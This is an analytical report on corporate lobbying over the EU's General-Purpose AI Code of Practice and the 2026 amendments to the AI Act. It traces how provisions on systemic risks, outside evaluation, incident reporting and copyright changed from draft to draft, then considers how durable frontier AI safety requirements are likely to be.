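Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For January 2025, the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* lists five working-group meetings in one week, a workshop for model providers the next week, and one for member states the week after.

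In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. They reported that the list for the provider workshops included 15 American companies, nearly half of those invited, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

About 350 other organisations could attend only large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and could vote for one another's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they received the document under discussion. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council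 asked for a full list of participants but never got one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports a Commission spokesperson's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own timetable. Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission in a private meeting in January, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the organisations. But the chairs didn't decide by majority vote, and a company in a workshop of thirty can explain a problem, answer questions about it and suggest a solution.

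The Commission had good reasons to hold separate workshops for providers, who know which tests are feasible and were the ones meant to sign the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The more serious problem is that, according to the campaign groups' sources, the organisers promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops but never did. An independent researcher could not correct a mistaken technical claim without knowing that a company had made it.

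In the last round, the European Commission added workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models, announcing them in *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told civil society groups at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible. These groups have some reason to care about the difference in access, because Logeart found that comments on EU rules succeed somewhat more often when the sender has met senior officials.

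### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The campaign groups also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with several model developers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

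Insiders told the campaign groups that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries seem the most sensitive part of this work, because the chairs may never notice if a contractor leaves an argument out of a summary of several hundred submissions. But the campaign groups produced no evidence that this happened, and the thirteen experts wrote the code themselves.

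Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman before the final code appeared. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups argued the Commission should have rejected any contractor with a vested commercial interest. They could cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about awarding policy work to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, was more cautious, saying that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the important question was whether the contractors had declared them. An Ombudsman finding in the groups' favour could not have undone the code.

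### Four provisions from draft to draft

The code has dozens of provisions. Four of them show how differently the same process could treat different demands.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Always a systemic risk | Always a systemic risk | For "potential consideration" | Developers must consider it but may decide it is not systemic |
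| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for some risks, under two conditions | The default, with exceptions | The default, with exceptions |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Copyright checks on training data from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Assurances, plausibility checks and samples | Reasonable efforts to learn how the data was collected | No separate duty |

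### The list of systemic risks

The code has a main list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, even if it disagrees. Signatories have much more freedom with risks not on the list, so both sides cared about what was on it.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination and gave the example of many organisations using a model to make important automated decisions about people.

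Google and Microsoft then sent papers to national governments asking for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained both papers and found that the companies had used identical words for the request. The chairs made this change in the third draft, cutting the main list to four risks and making non-discrimination one example among "other types of risks for potential consideration". A developer had to assess such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

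The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or drew on a common source, such as a trade association's draft, but not that their papers caused the change. The chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most capable models, and that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt better with the rest. Their reasoning follows the Act's definition of systemic risk. It is also reasonable, because a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as an advanced model.

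Some evidence suggests that officials had doubts about the list before they received any complaints about the second draft. In a note in that draft, the AI Office warned that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the code, and that parts of the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. But this doesn't explain why discrimination in particular was removed. The companies' papers probably had some influence, but only an internal document from early 2025 could show how much.

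The campaign groups are less convincing when they say the second draft introduced the division between mandatory and optional risks. The first draft already had a secondary set of risks, including privacy violations and harm to democratic processes, that signatories "may" identify as systemic. The second draft strengthened the wording by committing signatories to consider such risks.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the AI Act, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to express "great concern" about the third draft. Civil society groups objected in an open letter that protections against child sexual abuse material, privacy violations and other abuses of fundamental rights had become voluntary.

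They regained some of what they had lost when the final text was published. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept only four risks on the main list, but signatories must now also compile a list of other possible systemic risks, drawing on a set of examples. These examples include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, public mental health and the concentration of power. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk.

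A developer can no longer ignore the risk of discrimination, but it can still examine that risk and conclude that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The companies therefore kept most of what they had gained in the third draft. The campaign groups' report was published ten weeks before the final code, so it doesn't cover this partial reversal.

### Outside evaluation

Microsoft had wanted the AI Act not to require outside evaluation, and legislators left the requirement out. The chairs brought the idea back in the first draft of the code, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. The draft did not define what counted as sufficient, and the chairs asked participants how to account for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

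Developers replied that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the duty might turn into a system of official approval before release. Some commenters wanted outside evaluation to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft. As a compromise, the chairs' second draft required outside assessors for a risk only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own tests and explain why.

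In the third draft, outside assessment became the default for every systemic risk the developer had identified. A developer could avoid it by showing that its model was at least as safe as one already on the market. The older model had to have no known serious safety flaws, and it had to have either gone through the code's risk process or been available before 2 May 2025. The new model could not have additional capabilities or score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the developer had to foresee no new way for it to cause systemic harm. A model that advanced the state of the art could hardly meet these conditions, so the exception would mainly help developers of smaller or less capable models.

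Developers got some concessions in the same draft. The chairs delayed the duty until November 2025 because of complaints about the shortage of evaluators. They confirmed that a developer could turn down evaluators who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left the developer with no evaluator. For research after release, they replaced "non-restrictive access" with access through a programming interface, and let developers set stricter conditions for more sensitive versions of a model.

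Still, this was a net gain for supporters of outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that criticised much of the third draft, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves. The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface went further, proposing to require third-party assessment by default and exempt only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It argued that a firm requirement would also give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market.

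The final code, which the European Commission published in July, requires outside evaluation of a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Interface got the default it wanted, but the exception for similar models remained. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who sign accept a duty that the industry had kept out of the Act.

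### Incident reporting

Under the AI Act, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The first two drafts repeated this phrase without specifying a number of days. The second also directed signatories to focus on incidents that were easier to identify. Its examples included deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and environmental damage, but not violations of fundamental rights, which the Act also counts as serious incidents.

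Several commenters objected to this passage, and many participants asked for clearer timelines. For the third draft, the chairs removed the passage and adapted the deadlines that the Act already set for high-risk AI systems. A developer had to report:

- within 2 days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- within 5 days after a serious cybersecurity incident, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
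- within 10 days after grave physical harm to a person;
- within 15 days after other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

Samwald and colleagues kept these time limits in the final code but made the reporting duty stricter in other ways. Harm to health now explicitly includes harm to mental health, which matters for chatbots that people confide in. A developer must report harm when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused it, so it can't wait for a full investigation. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

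The second draft required signatories to keep incident records for 12 months. Commenters said this was too short, so the chairs extended the period to 36 months in the third draft and to five years in the final code.

Later drafts eased developers' commitment to report near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The first draft committed signatories to reporting them, while the second only encouraged it. Under the third, developers had to describe a known near miss only if a serious incident followed, as part of the report on that incident.

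Industry seems to have objected little to the rest. The chairs noted broad agreement that incident reporting was important, and a fixed deadline also helps companies, because they no longer have to guess what "undue delay" means. The time limits are also weaker than they appear, because for most kinds of harm the period starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that monitors its model poorly may therefore never have to report anything.

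### Copyright

Developers fought hardest over copyright. An AI governance worker at a non-profit told the campaign groups that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. In a document for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

One dispute was about training data that developers get from others. The first draft required developers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such data. Under the second draft, a developer would seek assurances that the supplier had complied with copyright law and check whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the developer would examine random samples from the dataset, but would not have to check every work.

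Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and reverse the burden of proof. The chairs largely conceded. The third draft required developers to make only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that gathered a third-party dataset had obeyed robots.txt. The final code has no separate duty on third-party datasets.

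Developers did less well on the rules about what their models produce. Under the second draft, they would make "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training material so closely that it can reproduce it. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises copyrighted works and repeatedly produces infringing copies. In the final code, the chairs replaced this with a duty to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output. They also strengthened the third draft's rule on sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as pirate sites, so that signatories must exclude these sites from data collection rather than make reasonable efforts to avoid them.

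The third draft still required signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms and conditions, although the chairs exempted models released under free and open-source licences. The draft weakened a separate duty on overfitting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the change when they write that the ban on infringing uses became a promise to make reasonable efforts.

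Authors did not get the thing they wanted most, a title-by-title list of the works used in training. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without one, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The code does let authors complain to a developer, but they may find it hard to substantiate a complaint without knowing whether the developer used their book.

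### How strong the campaign groups' case is

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that the largest technology companies had used their better access to get a much weaker code. They said that between the second and third drafts, obligations generally became encouragements and "best efforts" became "reasonable efforts". The Ada Lovelace Institute said that by the third draft the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, said that the third draft's requirements had moved further from the spirit of the AI Act.

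Changes outside the four provisions also support them. The second draft had many "key performance indicators", such as the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The chairs dropped them all from the third draft. After providers complained about paperwork, the chairs also removed a duty to check whether a company was following its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks. And they required companies to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

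But some of the losses were smaller than they looked. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, thought the chairs had cut back protections for whistleblowers. The second draft's protections had mostly restated an EU directive that applies anyway, and commenters had warned that paraphrasing it could create legal confusion. The chairs moved the reference to the directive into an explanatory passage and added a short promise not to retaliate, which also covers companies too small for parts of the directive to apply to them.

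The third draft weakened the rules on discrimination and copyright but tightened those on outside evaluation and incident reporting, so unequal access can't have weakened the text throughout. The final code was stricter than the third draft in several places. For example, Samwald and colleagues restored the check on whether companies follow their own frameworks, including a review of past failures to do so. The campaign groups' account fits the third draft fairly well but the final code only partly.

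Industry was not satisfied with the final code either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, still considered it too prescriptive. This is weak evidence about whose views prevailed, because a lobby group has little reason to call rules light while officials are deciding how to apply them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaign groups, was more positive and said that the drafters had taken most of its advice. That would show preference attainment, meaning that the code matched what the group wanted, but the chairs might have made the same choices without its advice.

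The companies' influence is also difficult to separate from political pressure. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, before the third draft came out, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that regulation could "kill" the technology, and Virkkunen promised to apply the AI Act in a way that favoured innovation. The United States Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but press reports of it date from late April, so it is unlikely to explain the third draft. The chairs still tightened several provisions after the letter.

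The drafters' notes only partly help to separate these causes, because the drafters rarely identified who made a request more specifically than "providers", "some stakeholders" or "many stakeholders". The final code has no such notes, so there is no comparable explanation of the changes the chairs made after March 2025, when the public could no longer see the drafts.

### The threat not to sign

The code needed signatures from the companies it was meant to restrain. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil society representative told campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without the large developers, and that the drafters had to offer those companies enough to get them to sign.

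No charity could make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out of the process in protest, but the code could work without its signature. Other groups considered leaving but stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, though they also worried that staying helped to legitimise it.

The companies' leverage was limited because a developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act. If the code had failed, the Commission could also have set common rules itself through an implementing act. But that would have taken time, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025. Refusing to sign also carried little immediate risk, because the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026.

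In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral said they would sign, and Microsoft was on the list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google may have been bluffing when it cast doubt on its participation, or the chairs may have changed the code enough to persuade it to sign. But Meta's refusal shows that at least one company was not bluffing, so the drafters had reason to take such threats seriously.

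Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. This suggests that xAI found the duties on dangerous capabilities easier to accept than those on training data. The choice also fits the insiders' account of where the industry had pushed hardest.

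## The reopening of the AI Act in 2025 and 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them and to change several other parts of the Act. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is one EU law that amends several others), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

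### From the call for evidence to the vote

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how officials gathered views on a wider digital package that included the AI proposal. In spring 2025 they ran three public consultations on related plans for AI uptake, cybersecurity and data. Each included questions on simplifying the rules, and together they drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on the package itself ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 512 responses. Officials also surveyed small firms and held "reality checks", focus groups where participants describe the practical problems and costs of complying. Commissioners held three formal dialogues with stakeholders, but these were about data policy, data protection and cybersecurity.

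These numbers overstate how much comment the AI Act received, because the call for evidence also covered subjects such as data sharing and cybersecurity. Officials had already drawn up its scope before people commented, and the proposal came out only five weeks after the call closed. The responses could therefore probably refine the amendments more easily than they could change which parts of the Act to reopen.

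The Commission's main practical reason for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies can use to show that a system meets the Act, and some governments had not yet set up the authorities to supervise compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law, states in its preamble that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

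The political reason for reopening the Act was competitiveness. National leaders called for simpler EU laws at three summits in 2025, and in October they specifically asked for a digital package. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save businesses at least €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and public authorities another €1 billion. It called the amendments technical and said they would preserve the protection of fundamental rights.

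Late standards are a good reason for a delay, whoever lobbied for one, but they don't explain the other changes. The European Commission reports that stakeholders repeatedly told it that simplification often meant clarifying how to apply the rules more than changing them. In response, it planned twelve sets of guidelines on the AI Act, but it also proposed changing the rules.

Parliament and the Council finished in about seven months, compared with three years for the original Act. Parliament adopted its own amendments in March, and by mid-May the Council had committed to accepting the compromise text. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members approved that text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

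### What the new law delayed, removed and added

| Effect | Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk systems listed by use, such as recruitment software | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
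| Delayed | Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Delayed | National regulatory sandboxes | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |
| Removed | Direct high-risk duties for machinery | In the AI Act | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Reduced | AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, with no guaranteed level |
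| Reduced | "Safety components", which can make a product's AI high-risk | Broad definition | Leaves out functions such as convenience or performance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety |
| Reduced | Registration of listed systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Required | Still required, with two fewer items of information |
| Reduced | Paperwork and maximum fines for companies just above the small-business limit | As for large companies | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines |
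| Added | Sexual images | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Added | Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Only providers of high-risk systems could use it | Others may too, where strictly necessary |
| Added | Powers of the AI Office | Supervised systems whose provider had also built the underlying model | Sole supervisor of most such systems, and of AI in the largest online platforms |

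The delay also exempts more systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One unit sold before the start date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Many firms update their software often, though, and a significant redesign ends the exemption.

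The negotiations added the machinery change and the ban on sexual images, which were not in the Commission's proposal and whose wording the Commission had not consulted on. The machinery change was a substantial concession to manufacturers, and the ban was the strictest new rule in the package. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

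### The duties on general-purpose models

Legislators left the duties on developers of general-purpose models almost untouched. They did not amend the articles that define systemic risk and set out these duties, and they kept the August 2026 date from which the Commission could fine developers. The law firm Steptoe likewise concludes in a client note, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the amendments neither suspend nor defer these duties.

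Some of the surrounding rules did change. The Act had let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have made the code generally valid across the EU. The Commission can now only publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The European Union explains that such codes have "limited legal effect" because following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, so the change matters little to those that signed the code of July 2025. But it removes one way to extend a voluntary code to companies that refused to sign. The Commission kept its separate power to set common rules if a code proves inadequate.

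For the largest developers, supervision became stricter in some respects. When a company builds both a model and a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office is now generally the only enforcer of the Act's rules on the chatbot. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose fines. Companies may still prefer this to answering to 27 national authorities. Legislators also introduced fines for suppliers, including those of AI models, that fail to agree in writing what information and technical access the maker of a high-risk system will receive.

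### Testing the article-by-article comparison

Campaigners said the Commission had written the package to suit the largest technology companies. The most detailed case for this is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, published in January 2026, when only the proposals existed. It prints the Commission's wording for eight changes alongside quotations from lobbying papers. Three of the changes concerned the AI Act, and the other five concerned data protection and came from a separate proposal in the digital package.

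The groups linked seven of the eight changes mainly to large technology companies and their associations. They linked the eighth, which would let companies make more decisions about people entirely by automated means, mainly to insurers, though they expected technology companies to benefit too.

That admission makes the rest more credible, and readers can check the quotations. The dates of some papers also help to show that the requests came first. Google, for example, sent one to the German government on 16 August 2025, three months before the proposal. The comparison therefore shows that companies asked for much of what the Commission later proposed, but it is much weaker evidence that the Commission proposed it because they had asked.

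The groups give no rule for choosing the eight changes. Their comparison leaves out the digital package's single channel for reporting cybersecurity incidents, its repeal of a law on how online platforms treat their business users, and its merger of several data laws. Including these might have raised or lowered the share of matches. But if the groups picked changes because they looked favourable to technology companies, they would have found many matches even if those companies had little influence.

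They also started from the changes and looked for a demand behind each one, so they never counted the demands that failed. The comparison would look the same whether companies had won seven of 14 demands, a success rate of 50 per cent, or seven of 140, a rate of 5 per cent.

Even the quotations the groups selected include requests that the Commission did not fully grant. Meta wanted the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, but the Commission proposed to delay only part of the Act. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted to abolish both the mandatory registration of AI systems and the databases. The Commission proposed to drop registration only for systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk.

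Some of the matches between what companies requested and what the Commission proposed are loose. People in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse when answering would take a disproportionate effort. The Commission proposed that they could refuse when someone abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Either change would make refusal easier, but a company might be able to refuse a journalist's simple request under the Commission's proposal and not under Google's.

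The German government had also called for limits on such requests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that technology companies were behind this, but in the paper they cite as evidence, Google asked Germany for the different test. They also acknowledge that telecoms companies and publishers had lobbied for years against strict consent rules for cookies. The Trump administration backed the delay to the AI Act, national leaders wanted simpler digital rules, and the standards were late, so the Commission might well have proposed a delay without any lobbying from Meta or Google.

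The three AI Act changes can now be compared with the adopted law.

| Subject | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | DigitalEurope: abolish it. Dot Europe: exempt systems that providers have justified as not posing a significant risk | Exempt those systems | They must still register, but with less information |
| Delay | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards or similar guidance appear. Meta: pause the Act | Postpone part of the Act by almost a year and a half | Fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
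| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it where "necessary" | Allow it where "strictly necessary" |

Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, wanted the registration exemption. The proposal included it, but the final text did not. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now had called the exemption "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Objections like his may have persuaded legislators to keep the registration duty, but it is impossible to tell from the final text whose objections influenced them.

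Industry gained on all three points compared with the 2024 Act but did worse on registration and sensitive data than under the proposal, so the baseline again affects who seems to have won. The comparison also could not include the machinery change, which came later and mainly helps manufacturers. A fuller test would list every request, from all sides, in the 512 responses to the call for evidence and record how far the proposal and the law each met it.

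### Complaints that the package did too little

Technology lobbyists were already calling for further deregulation of the AI Act by January 2026, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Meta had wanted a pause to give the EU time to make "meaningful reforms" before applying the rules, so a delay that left most of them in place was only part of what it asked for.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo similarly argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time.

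Raposo is right that most of the requirements for high-risk systems are the same as in 2024. A company that launches a new recruitment tool in 2028 will face much the same duties as before, but later. But "cosmetic" understates the change for a company with a product already on sale, which may never have to make that design comply, and for a machinery maker that no longer falls directly under the Act's main duties.

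The delay also gives companies more time to seek the reforms they wanted. Alongside the proposal, the Commission launched a Digital Fitness Check, a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, with a wide public consultation. The Commission expects to identify further changes to propose in the second half of its term, which ends in 2029, so it could reopen the high-risk duties again around the time they are due to start. It plans to formally evaluate the AI Act in 2029.

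### Shortcuts in the simplification drive

The digital package had a staff working document and a four-week call for evidence instead of the usual impact assessment and 12-week public consultation. The public had even less opportunity to comment on other proposals in the simplification drive.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) appeared on 25 November, six days after the digital proposals. It contains a finding of maladministration about three other sets of proposals: one reducing companies' sustainability duties, one on migrant smuggling, and one relaxing environmental conditions for farmers. The inquiry did not cover the digital package.

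In all three cases the Commission had skipped the impact assessment and the public consultation, citing urgency. Its rules don't define "urgent", and it had relied on reasons as different as competitiveness, geopolitical trends and farmers' protests. The Ombudsman objected that such a broad reading would let the Commission's leaders treat any situation as urgent. The Commission had also failed to keep proper records of its decisions to skip steps. On the sustainability proposal, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48. In the farming case, according to the complainants, it published the document setting out its evidence seven months after the law passed.

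In its defence, the Commission cited the guidelines' disclaimer that they are not legally binding. But the Ombudsman pointed out that under EU case law, an institution that publishes internal rules limits its own discretion and can't simply depart from them.

The Commission is now revising the guidelines. In April 2026 it listed what it would consider in deciding whether a proposal was urgent: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last criterion is broad enough to cover almost anything the Commission's leaders want to do quickly. The Commission also said that outsiders would take part in urgent law-making mainly through a call for evidence, with targeted consultations optional. It prepared the digital package in much the same way.

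The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) reports that the Commission also promised to keep records of exemptions, justify them in the proposal, and publish its supporting analysis within three months. In February it had said this analysis would include a summary of stakeholder input, but it left the summary out of the April list. The complainants also objected that the commissioner responsible for simplification decides on exemptions, even for that commissioner's own proposals. When the Ombudsman closed the cases in June, the Commission had still not made clear what concrete steps it would take.

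Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, later investigated a roundtable that had replaced the public consultation on the sustainability package. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) found that at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the Commission's list of participants for 6 February 2025 represented business. Only 13 were self-declared non-governmental organisations. Excluding EU-level associations, the participants came from 12 of the 27 member states. Twelve of the listed organisations were missing from the EU's register of lobbyists.

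The group needed 17 months to obtain the list. The Commission normally has to publish its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, but not meetings it initiates to collect information or expertise.

Kergueno and colleagues describe the result as a risk of "policy capture". They present strong evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence. ExxonMobil met the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, the day before the roundtable and later said that one of the sustainability laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". But ExxonMobil was describing the success of its own lobbying, and nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed after a more balanced meeting. The figures on small firms are more awkward for the Commission, because relief for small and medium-sized businesses was a main justification for the package. Those businesses and their representatives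 accounted for less than 4 per cent of the combined meetings of Dombrovskis, his personal staff and Parliament's lead negotiator during the current term.

None of this necessarily applies to the AI Act, because anyone could answer the call for evidence on the digital package. But officials also held reality checks for that package. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the planned guidelines contain no requirements on transparency, balance or registration for such meetings. If that doesn't change, researchers who study the next round of changes to the AI Act can read the written submissions, but may again have to wait more than a year to learn whom officials invited to the meetings.

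## How durable frontier AI safety requirements are

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties on high-risk systems but hardly changed those on the most capable general-purpose models. Several governments have adopted or planned similar *frontier AI safety requirements* since 2024. These require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to take steps such as assessing risks, letting outsiders evaluate a model, keeping it secure and reporting serious incidents. A requirement is *durable* if it keeps its content and force through later drafting, review and enforcement.

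A developer deciding whether to build an evaluation team needs some idea of which requirements will still apply in 2030, as does a campaign group deciding whether to spend a year on a code of practice, although lasting does not make a bad rule good.

### Four ways to lose a requirement

Legislators can repeal or delay a safety requirement, such as a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days. Kergueno and colleagues recount how the EU repealed large companies' obligation to adopt a climate transition plan in February 2026. If legislators delay the start of incident reporting from 2026 to 2028, companies don't have to report for those two years, and for longer if legislators delay it again.

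*Dilution* keeps the duty but rewords it to require less. The new text might say "where feasible", or define a serious incident so narrowly that few events qualify. *Non-enforcement* leaves the text unchanged, but nobody checks whether companies comply or acts when they don't.

Opponents can usually see a repeal or delay coming because it takes a vote or a formal order, but they have to read closely to notice dilution. Non-enforcement may leave no document at all, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator is doing nothing or quietly preparing a case.

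A requirement can also weaken without being amended, as technology changes. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law will not cover those models. Critics made this objection to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They feared that its threshold would eventually cover routine development and miss smaller models with worrying capabilities, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports.

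### The erosion argument

The research on lobbying suggests a pessimistic argument about all such requirements:

1. Officials settle the details in repeated rounds that few people follow.
2. The regulated firms are few, and they hold much of the technical knowledge that officials need.
3. Comments succeed more often when the sender has access to officials.
4. Officials and legislators seldom restore what they have cut.
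5. Requirements therefore weaken over time.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. It needs a further assumption, that firms mostly use their advantages to ask for less, and it depends on the size of the changes as well as their frequency:

expected change per round = (chance of an addition × its size) − (chance of a cut × its size)

Suppose we score a requirement's strictness from 0 to 100. Firms win a cut of 5 points in six rounds out of ten, and a scandal leads to an addition of 40 points in one round out of ten. The expected change per round is 0.1 × 40 − 0.6 × 5 = +1, so the requirement gets stricter on average even though firms win six times as often as their opponents. If the scandal adds only 20 points, the expected change is −1 and the requirement weakens. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why counting wins and losses isn't enough to tell whether a requirement will get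 stricter or weaker, since a lot depends on how governments react to accidents.

### Who follows the details

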